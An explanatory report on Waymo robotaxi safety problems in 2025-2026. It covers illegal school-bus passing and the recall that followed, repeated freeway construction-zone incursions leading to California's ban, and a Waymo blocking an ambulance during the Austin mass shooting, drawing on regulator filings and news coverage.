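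Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote workers. Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, had already asked the Transportation Department in February to look into Waymo's staff in the Philippines. When Markey published his findings, no federal standards covered remote workers' qualifications or response times. An NHTSA investigation could address Waymo's main reason for withholding its figures, because the agency can demand data from a company and keep genuine trade secrets confidential.

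## Why did Waymo cars keep passing stopped school buses?

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses for at least two reasons. In the fall of 2025, new software led some of them to stop for a bus and then drive on too soon. In January 2026, a remote assistance worker wrongly told a waiting car that a bus's signals were off. Waymo finished replacing the faulty software on November 17, 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped buses in Austin until at least late March 2026. NHTSA is now checking whether the repair worked.

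All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, according to Education Week (2026). The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign hinged to its left side. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped, and on undivided roads this applies to traffic in both directions. The *National Stop Arm Violation Count*, run by NASDPTS, an association of state school-transport directors, describes students as most vulnerable in the "danger zone" outside the bus. Children often cross in front of the bus, which hides them from passing drivers, so passing is dangerous even when no one is hit.

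### Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the road past its entire left side while students were getting off nearby. It passed the bus's crossing arm, a bar on the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video of the incident.

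NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on October 17. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists only the Atlanta incident, but the agency judged that others had very likely occurred, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta news prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo passing them, but by November 20 the district had found 19 cases since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week.

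Austin ISD's lawyers sent Waymo that count in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They wrote that five of the passes came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that new software was in place. In one, the Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop running in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

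Waymo refused to pause during those hours. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo would have lost some of Austin's busiest times of day, but Austin was a small part of its business.

The five later passes were weaker evidence against the new software than the district thought. Waymo installed the update in stages between November 5 and November 17, and the last of the 19 passes took place on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Some or all of the five cars may have been running the old version, but then Waymo's assurance was premature.

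The next incident, on December 1, was harder to explain because every car had received the update by two weeks earlier. A Waymo passed a bus that was loading students. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, Sneed said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The incident brought the district's count to 20.

### What the recall repaired

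On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned to recall the cars to apply that fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2. The next day, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions about every known incident, the part remote workers had played, and how often each car had encountered a stopped bus (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*). A company that fails to answer such a request can face penalties of up to about $139 million.

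Waymo filed the recall on December 10, more than three weeks after finishing the repair. An ordinary carmaker has to write to owners about a recall, and many of them then take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its cars and can install new software on all of them, so the recall was mainly a legal report of the defect, the number of cars affected, the sequence of events and the remedy. It didn't take any cars off the road, and NHTSA didn't have to test the new software before Waymo used it. The agency can investigate later if the problem seems to continue.

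The defect came from a feature designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature already existed, but the August 2025 software changed the cars' predictions, causing some to drive on from a stopped school bus to get out of the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, cars with the November update no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. The update also included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, which the report doesn't describe.

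This probably fixed the error it was aimed at, but there are signs that the error was not the only cause. Waymo's engineers found it in October while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses, so some cars must have been passing them before the increase. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the defect, all from September 25 to November 14, while the Austin district alone had counted 19 passes by then. Some of those 19 may not have led to a citation that Waymo knew about, but others may have had a different cause.

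The recall report also omits the December 1 incident, although Waymo filed the report nine days after it. Waymo may not have received a citation by then, or it may have decided that something else had gone wrong. Claims Journal reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, acknowledged in February 2026 that the update was not a total fix, because every encounter with a bus is different.

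To help Waymo find the remaining problems, the district lent it a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers in early December, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. "After that, they had another two or three violations," Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That isn't surprising, because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so a few illegal passes a week would mean a failure rate of perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, a hundred trial runs would have about a 90% chance of showing no failures. A parking lot also lacks the passing traffic and awkward viewing angles that can cause a car to make mistakes on a real street.

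### January 12 on East Oltorf Street

By mid-January the district had counted 24 passes, four more than it had by December 1. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported. The agency published a preliminary account of one incident on March 3, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

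At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound turn lane and no median, so traffic on both sides had to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed between it and the bus, in the westbound lane next to the bus.

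The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car went by on its right. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles had passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hit.

The Waymo had stopped correctly and was still waiting when the worker gave it the wrong answer, so the cause was different from the defect in the recall. The worker was in the United States, not the Philippines, so location doesn't explain the mistake either. The NTSB hasn't explained why the worker answered "No". The worker may have misread the video, misunderstood the question, or seen the bus at a moment when passing cars blocked the view.

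The car's software had referred the question to a worker because it could not answer it reliably, so it had little basis for rejecting the worker's answer. A wrong "no" could have put a child in danger, while a wrong "yes" would only have made the car wait briefly. Waymo could therefore reasonably require stronger evidence before letting a car move, such as a second worker's agreement or a clear view of the folded stop arm.

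The NTSB has described what happened but has not yet determined a probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). It is also looking at other incidents in Austin, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. The agency added another case after a Waymo passed a bus on March 25 while children were loading, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

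### NHTSA's second look

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a past recall fixed the defect, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, puts that at nearly three-quarters of the fleet, though it is closer to two-thirds of the 4,488 driverless cars that Waymo recalled for another reason that month. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA closed the investigation it had begun after the Atlanta video. If it finds the remedy inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

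NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 17, 2025. It keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Still, its reason for opening the query suggests that more late incidents occurred than the public knew about. Published records for Austin show 19 passes before the repair was complete and about six afterward. If NHTSA counted all 19, at least 20 incidents must have followed the repair, in Austin or elsewhere.

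Waymo may have reported many of those incidents itself. NHTSA had asked the company for incidents that its own monitoring had caught, as well as those that led to a citation. The agency also defined incidents broadly, including passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm, which may not always be illegal.

Waymo's cars could have become much less likely to pass a stopped school bus after the repair, even though most of the incidents happened then. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while NHTSA had many more months of driving to consider afterward. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between the fall of 2025 and the following March. NHTSA asked Waymo for the figures needed to calculate the rate of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, but neither has published them.

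### Waymo's defense

Waymo points out that none of these incidents caused a collision. It also told NHTSA that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people, because all its sensors were working. Working sensors reduce the danger, but they can't see through a bus. The child a Waymo struck in Santa Monica that January had come out from behind an SUV. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety, because human drivers who pass a stopped school bus usually don't hit anyone either.

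Drivers illegally pass stopped school buses very often. In a national survey during the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes in a single day, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*. That is more than one for every two buses. School Bus Fleet (2026) puts the national estimate based on the survey at 38.4 million a year.

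When Waymo announced its recall, it said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The survey can't confirm this because it gives no human failure rate to compare with Waymo's. It counts the drivers who pass a stopped bus but not the far larger number who wait.

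A rough comparison from Austin suggests that, before the repair, Waymo's cars probably passed stopped school buses more often per mile than human drivers did. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and they record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 195 per week of school. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars accounted for about 1.5 a week, or 0.8%. If Waymo had 200 cars in the city at the time, and each drove as far as five private cars, its fleet drove as much as 1,000 private cars. That would be 0.8% of the traffic only if Austin had about 130,000 private cars. The city has roughly a million people, so the real number is surely several times higher, and Waymo's share of the driving was probably smaller than its share of the illegal passes.

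Waymo's record in Austin improved after that, but not immediately. The five passes from December 1 to mid-January happened in about five weeks of school, excluding the winter break, so the rate had fallen only from 1.5 a week to about one. The only later Austin pass to become public was the one on March 25. In November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations since March. Schools were open for about 20 weeks of that time, and at the previous fall's rate, the Austin cameras alone would have caught about 30 passes. If Waymo's statement is complete, its cars have become much better at stopping for school buses, and its claim to do better than human drivers may now be true in Austin.

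But a citation requires someone to record the pass. Austin's bus drivers missed all the early passes, and the district found them only by going back through its camera footage. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents, which could reflect careful driving or a lack of footage. Waymo also chose to report citations, although NHTSA had asked about every pass it knew of.

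The comparison also misses that human drivers and Waymo respond differently to fines. Hafezizadeh says fewer drivers in Austin have become repeat offenders since the cameras arrived, presumably because a $300 ticket deters them. At that price, all 24 of Waymo's passes up to mid-January would have cost it $7,200, which won't change how a company valued at $126 billion designs its software. The pressure has to come from regulators, but NHTSA didn't open its recall query until almost a year after the repair.

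## Why were Waymo cars taken off the freeways?

Waymo suspended its freeway service twice in 2026, in May and again in November, because its cars kept driving into lanes closed for construction. The second time, California ordered the cars off its freeways after the state's DMV decided on November 11 that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country.

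### What freeways add to the service

Waymo drove on California freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to a company spokesperson cited in Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). A year later it used freeways in five markets: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

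Freeways matter most for long trips, such as those to airports and between suburbs. San Francisco's airport is about 14 miles from downtown, beside Highway 101. The drive takes 14 minutes at 60 mph, but it would take 42 on ordinary streets at an average of 20 mph, including stops. Many customers wouldn't accept the longer trip, and each ride by those who did would occupy a car for 28 more minutes. Freeway access hasn't dramatically changed Waymo's ride count so far, but it determines which trips the company can sensibly offer.

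### Why a closed lane is hard to recognize

In some ways, freeways are easier for driverless cars than city streets. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Yeshiva University, points out in TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* that freeways have no pedestrians, cyclists or cross traffic. Most of the time, a car only has to stay in its lane and keep its distance.

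The car's map shows where the lanes normally run, so when a road crew closes one for the night, the map is wrong until someone updates it. The car has to work out the new layout from signs, cones and flashing arrow boards, which differ from site to site and move as the work progresses. Cones along a closed freeway lane may stand 100 feet apart, leaving gaps wide enough to drive through. Past the cones, the closed lane can look clear until the car reaches the crew.

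Speed makes mistakes much more dangerous. "It's very easy to kill someone at 65 miles per hour," Wansley said. A car traveling at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25 mph and needs nearly seven times the distance to brake to a stop. Road crews often work on foot with only cones between them and the traffic.

### The first suspension

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs announcing that a freeway ramp was closed and entered a construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, all six closures were planned in advance, so the company could have known about them before its cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars and staff more aware of closures.

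On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones from an open freeway lane into the closed lanes next to it, where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Waymo told NHTSA that each car's software had failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second explanation is plausible. If a vehicle is merging awkwardly ahead, an empty lane alongside can look like the safest place to go, and the software may enter it if it gives too little weight to the cones marking it as closed. The school-bus defect of 2025 was a similar error of priorities.

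Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. The company emphasized in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that the move was voluntary and that it had notified state and federal regulators. Its safety board asked for more data on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later.

The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car down if it might already be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave remote assistance workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. It installed the software on all its driverless cars between June 16 and June 29, and began resuming freeway operations on June 25. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

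### Highway 101 and Interstate 280

The problem returned within months. Rivers reports that Waymo's next recall documents list 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes over 40 days, with eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

Two incidents a day apart prompted California's order. In the first, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, just south of San Francisco's airport. In the second, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to get past a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before the California Highway Patrol blocked its path. Another driver's video of the incident spread widely online.

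Sources disagree on the dates. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5 for Highway 101 and November 6 for Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places both in the previous week, which fits better with the three incidents that Waymo dates to November 9. If those incidents involved the three cars near Burlingame, the traffic break was on November 10 and the DMV acted the next day.

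The June software might not have helped on Interstate 280 even if it worked as designed. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen anywhere, with no cones or signs, and the only clue may be a patrol car weaving across the road ahead.

### What California ordered

The DMV imposed the restriction on November 11 and made it public on November 17. It applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo can't carry passengers or test empty cars on the state's freeways. It can still test with a trained specialist at the wheel, and its service on city streets is unchanged.

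The DMV could act without its usual 30 days' notice because it found an "imminent hazard." Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, told KQED that the hazard came from "recurring incursions" into zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. He said the incursions had continued after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May 18 incidents.

The order was milder than the DMV's 2023 suspension of Cruise's permits. But safety engineer Philip Koopman told TechSpot that it was a more forceful response than the industry usually gets from regulators.

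Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. It has since said that nobody reported a collision or injury in any of the 11 closed-lane incidents. The DMV didn't dispute this, but based its case on the danger to workers and the failure of earlier fixes.

The DMV has the better argument. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence about the risk of the next one. Even if one entry in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of 11 entries without one. And a collision in a work zone could kill several people.

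"Isolated" also poorly describes incidents that happened in clusters. Five cars entered Phoenix construction zones on one day in April, seven entered Bay Area closures on one day in May, and three entered the Burlingame closure in November. Such clusters are predictable because the cars run the same software. If one Waymo mishandles a layout of cones, the next is likely to do the same, whereas a second human driver may well get it right. Waymo can turn the shared software to its advantage only if it learns of the first mistake quickly enough to redirect the other cars.

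Waymo could fairly say that 11 entries may be few for the distance its cars drove on freeways, and that human drivers also enter closed lanes. But it hasn't published the freeway mileage needed for a comparison. The 82% reduction in injury crashes it often cites doesn't help, because it excludes freeways.

### The November recalls

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's driverless fleet, including those with the sixth-generation driving system. The two filings brought the company's recalls for the year to at least four.

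| Reported to NHTSA in 2026 | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | 3,791 | Car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Limits on where and in what weather cars drive; final fix still in development when Waymo filed |
| June 12 | 3,871 | Car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through at speed | New software on all cars by June 29 |
| November 19 | 4,488 | Car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue in it | Cars kept off freeways; final fix in development |
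| November 19 | 4,488 | Car may respond wrongly to an officer directing traffic | New software on all cars by November 6 |

The recall over officers directing traffic followed a collision. A Waymo was following an officer's signals at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, so the car apparently treated the instruction as over once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would normally remember the signal and wait. Waymo had finished updating the software almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

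Waymo issued the April recall because an empty car drove into floodwater that month during severe weather in San Antonio, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. A car can lose control in deep water. Waymo had only temporary limits to report as a remedy, and in May NHTSA asked it to amend its report to describe the permanent remedy.

In the freeway recall, Waymo again responded to a hazard it couldn't quickly teach its cars to handle by keeping them away from places where they might meet it. This protects people immediately but shrinks the service, and avoiding freeways shrinks it much more than avoiding roads that occasionally flood.

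### Getting back on the freeway

Before California lifts the restriction, Waymo must show that it has taken "effective corrective action". Paoletto reports that Waymo's cars must be able to safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. The DMV has set no deadline for its decision.

After the May incidents, Waymo announced the return to freeways as its own decision. In California, the DMV will now review the next fix before driverless cars return to freeways there.

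The order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo said it had paused freeway driving to "evaluate our performance". Waymo could resume freeway driving in those cities first, but that would be awkward while it has an open recall stating that its cars have a safety defect on freeways and that the only remedy so far is to stay off them. On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

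Proving that a new fix works will be harder without driverless cars on the road. The fleet had 11 known entries in 40 days, so a test fleet one-fortieth the size, driving the same roads in the same way, would have about one every five months even without a fix. Waymo can speed up testing by sending cars with specialists to as many closures as possible, building mock closures on test tracks, and replaying sensor recordings from the 11 incidents through the new software. The recordings can show whether the cars would now avoid those particular mistakes, but they are less useful for predicting how the cars would respond to a layout of cones they have never seen.

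## What happened when a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin?

Early on March 1, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped sideways across a street in downtown Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The car stayed there for two to three minutes, until a police officer climbed in and drove it into a parking garage. The ambulance took another route, and the head of Austin's emergency medical service (EMS) doesn't believe the blockage harmed any patient. A second blockage soon afterward involved more cars and probably lasted longer, but got much less attention.

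### The timeline

A gunman opened fire at Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street, just before 2 a.m. on a Sunday. He killed three people and injured 15 before police shot him dead.

| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:58 | First 911 calls |
| 1:59 or 2:00 | A paramedic and a police officer reach the bar |
| 2:03 | Police shoot the gunman |
| About 2:06 | A Waymo stops across Nueces Street and blocks an ambulance |
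| About 2:08 | An officer drives the Waymo into a garage |
| 2:09 | Medic 6, the ambulance that took the first patient, arrives |
| 2:14 | Medic 6 takes the first patient away |
| Some minutes after the first blockage | Four or five Waymos hold up ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe |

Most of these times come from a talk by the city's emergency crews, reported in EMS World, and from the city timeline in Community Impact's *Central Austin Edition* (2026). EMS commander Roger Patterson gave the time of the first blockage at a city hearing on April 29. The Austin Chronicle quotes him as saying it came "approximately eight minutes" into the emergency. The 2:08 entry is an estimate based on a bystander's video.

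If those times are right, the gunman had been dead for about three minutes when the car stopped, and no patient had yet left by ambulance, so the blocked ambulance was one of the first to approach the scene. It could have been Medic 6, in which case the delay was at most about three minutes.

### Two minutes on Nueces Street

The Waymo was empty because it was on its way to pick up a passenger. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that a rider had hailed the car after the shooting, according to the station's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Near the pickup spot, the car "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn". Another ambulance then appeared, and the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby officer".

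Waymo gave the Austin American-Statesman a slightly different account, quoted in the Dallas Observer's *Do Waymo Robo Taxis Need Way More Regulations?*, in which the car met emergency personnel and "immediately began making a U-turn to clear the way". Both versions could be true if emergency vehicles were blocking the road. But neither includes the fact that the car stopped across the street, and "assisted" understates what the officer had to do.

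The bystander's video lasts nearly two minutes. It shows the car sideways in the road, inching forward, while an ambulance waits with its lights flashing and people shout at the car to go. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) gives the most detailed timings. The officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and used his phone to scan a QR code on the car, the method in Waymo's guide for emergency workers to reach its staff. About 30 seconds later he was in the front seat. He talked to Waymo and took almost another minute to turn off the driving system and drive away.

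Accounts of how long the episode lasted range from "about a minute" to "several minutes", partly because people timed different things. The stages in the video add up to a little under two minutes. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, which could include time before filming began. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the officer moved the car within a minute and a half of arriving, which is consistent with those figures. The ambulance's delay was probably shorter, because it didn't wait for the street to clear.

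Accounts differ on whether the ambulance waited for the Waymo to be moved. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) quotes EMS spokesperson Christa Stedman, who said on the day of the shooting that the officer had moved the car "so ATCEMS units could proceed", referring to the city and county ambulance service. This suggests the ambulance waited. But *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) describes it turning around, and Patterson confirmed at the hearing that it took another route. Other emergency vehicles may have used Nueces Street once it was open.

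The role of Waymo's remote staff is the least clear. They can't drive the cars remotely, so they couldn't move this one off the street themselves. Waymo hasn't said publicly whether the car requested help before the officer arrived, or what advice it got. Futurism guessed in *Immovable Object* that the car was waiting for an overseas worker. No evidence has emerged for that, and the person who spoke to the officer was probably in the United States, because Waymo has a US team for dealing with the police.

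### The second blockage

Minutes later, firefighters set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. They found four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Battalion chief Matt Holmes told the April hearing that firefighters and police officers tried to wave the cars south for several minutes, while the traffic light changed several times. The cars moved only after emergency workers contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

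Police lieutenant William White said at the hearing that driverless cars had struggled to follow officers' directions since July 2023 and obeyed traffic lights more reliably. That can't fully explain this case, because the light must have turned green at least once while officers were waving the cars on. Something else was probably holding them back, possibly the crowd. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* describes another video from that night in which a Waymo froze because of all the pedestrians.

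### Did the delay affect patients?

Officials have consistently said the Nueces Street blockage made no significant difference. The day after the shooting, EMS chief Robert Luckritz said more than 20 units had responded, the first within 57 seconds. "We don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes," he said.

His conclusion is believable, mainly because treatment didn't depend on that ambulance. On busy nights, Austin stations paramedics downtown, each paired with a police officer, in small off-road vehicles that can get through crowds. One of these pairs arrived in 57 seconds, several minutes before the Waymo stopped. The city hasn't published how long the blocked ambulance took to get there.

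According to the Chronicle's report of the hearing, the assurance also covers only the first blockage, on Nueces Street, not the ambulances stuck at Guadalupe. Luckritz later said that crews had loaded most patients and driven them away within five minutes, so any effect at Guadalupe may also have been small. But it isn't clear how many ambulances were waiting there, how long they waited, or whether any had a patient aboard.

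The harshest criticism was about the harm such a delay could cause, whether or not it harmed anyone on March 1. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called blocking an ambulance during a mass-casualty response "an unacceptable operational failure" and said a system that can't handle sirens in a crisis should come off the road until the company fixes it. Council member Paige Ellis said the question was when, not if, such a situation would turn deadly. Paramedics were already at the shooting when this ambulance lost two minutes, but the same delay could happen on the way to a cardiac arrest where no other help is coming.

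### The zone that came late

Austin's emergency services already had a procedure for keeping robotaxis away from scenes where they expect many crews. They email driverless-car companies asking them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour or more. The Waymo on Nueces Street was about a block and a half from the bar.

Patterson said Waymo's avoidance zone on March 1 was "significantly smaller" than the city expected. Ellis, who chairs the council's mobility committee, told FOX 7 Austin that it was also late, starting about half an hour after the dispatchers' notice. Waymo replied that it had placed "initial avoidance zones" as soon as the city told it of an incident, and enlarged them as it learned more. Ellis's and Waymo's accounts could both be accurate if she was describing the larger zone.

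Ellis also said the half-hour delay came during "an active shooter situation", though police had shot the gunman by 2:03. The delay still mattered because it covered most of the time ambulances were coming and going. EMS World reported that the last patient left at 2:47, but the same article also puts the departure 22 minutes after the first shots, which would be about 2:20.

Even a zone drawn promptly might not have stopped the first car. The city and Waymo would have had about eight minutes from the first 911 call to send the notice, draw the zone and turn the car around. California's 2026 rules allow two minutes for the company's part alone. A faster zone would have had a better chance of preventing the later blockage, if it had reached Guadalupe Street. It could also have stopped new pickups. People leaving bars after a shooting want rides home, so without a zone the service keeps sending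 cars toward the emergency.

Waymo has since changed its rules for major incidents. It says its new zones match or exceed what the city asks for.

### A public meeting without Waymo

Five council members, including Ellis, wrote to Waymo later in March. They called it "unacceptable" that emergency workers had to turn their attention to moving a robotaxi, according to FOX 7 Austin, and invited the company to a joint meeting of two council committees on April 29.

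Waymo declined. It told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it had already given a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event to all five members' offices, more than 15 city officials and "the highest levels of state government". Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said a public forum was "probably not the most effective way to really get into the details".

She may be right about the engineering. Waymo can review a car's sensor recordings more usefully with a few officials than at a two-hour hearing. But some open questions, such as when the notice reached Waymo and whether the car had requested help, aren't technical or obviously sensitive. Waymo published a timeline of such details after the San Francisco power cut, but Austin residents have had to rely on a bystander's video and the city's account.

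The private talks also left the city without a firm promise. Council member Zo Qadri said before the meeting that Waymo hadn't committed, verbally or in writing, to the solutions city staff had proposed, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders to discuss interactions*. The meeting went ahead, and the City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) lists briefings by the police, fire and ambulance services. Holmes said the fire department had offered to stage training scenes for Waymo, with hose lines and hand signals, but the company had "yet to take us up on that".

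City staff recommended that all driverless-car companies set up zones around serious emergencies, share their disaster plans, join the city's emergency planning and meet regularly with officials.

### What Austin could do about it

Texas law let the city do little more than make these recommendations. The state's ban on local rules means Austin can't make companies share data or keep out of an area (Austin Monitor, 2023). The 1,000-foot zone is therefore a request, and Waymo broke no city rule by drawing a smaller one.

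Austin's police can still file complaints in court over traffic offenses, and the city tickets driverless cars for parking violations, according to a City of Austin briefing (2025). Because there is no driver to ticket, the citation goes to the registered owner, usually a corporation, and the court then has to work out which representative to summon, a court official told Axios (*Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles*, 2026). Waymo says it pays valid tickets.

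The state had little leverage on March 1 either, because its authorization rules weren't yet enforceable. The legislature had passed the underlying law in 2025, before the shooting, although EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) presents the new rules as following such incidents. Even now, the state would find it hard to meet its serious-injury standard for suspending a company, because Austin officials believe no patient suffered.

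The city has asked that officers be able to issue digital tickets and that the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles be able to restrict a company immediately after a serious crash. The second change wouldn't have applied on March 1, because there was no crash.

### Yielding without getting out of the way

Waymo responded to the council's complaints partly by pointing out that its cars in Austin had 80% fewer injury crashes than other drivers. The car on Nueces Street hit nothing, so the incident did not affect that figure.

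Waymo says the car detected the ambulance and yielded. Yielding normally means pulling to the side and stopping, but the car was halfway through a U-turn, so stopping blocked the street. It needed to finish the turn or back up, with pedestrians and emergency vehicles around it, but it only inched forward. Safety engineer Philip Koopman told Axios that people can "muddle through" unfamiliar situations like this, which machine learning handles worst. A human driver might have mounted the curb. Software that is very reluctant to move near pedestrians will hit fewer of them, but it could also leave a car stuck in a crowd.

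The records can't show how often Waymos block ambulances. Austin logged complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos between July 2024 and early March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026), but these cover many kinds of problem, and the city doesn't verify them. Human drivers block ambulances too, so a useful measure would compare how long emergency vehicles wait, per encounter, behind Waymos and behind human drivers. Waymo says its cars handle emergency vehicles smoothly at all hours, but it hasn't supported this claim with a count of successes and failures.

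Federal regulators no longer treat these failures as flukes. In June, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reported that a deputy constable had to drive another empty Waymo out of the way after a fatal gas explosion. The next month, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to driverless-car companies that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) reported that he called the inability to detect them and respond properly a "functional insufficiency" and gave the companies until the end of July to explain how they would fix it.

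## Who should move a robotaxi that is stuck in the way of an emergency?

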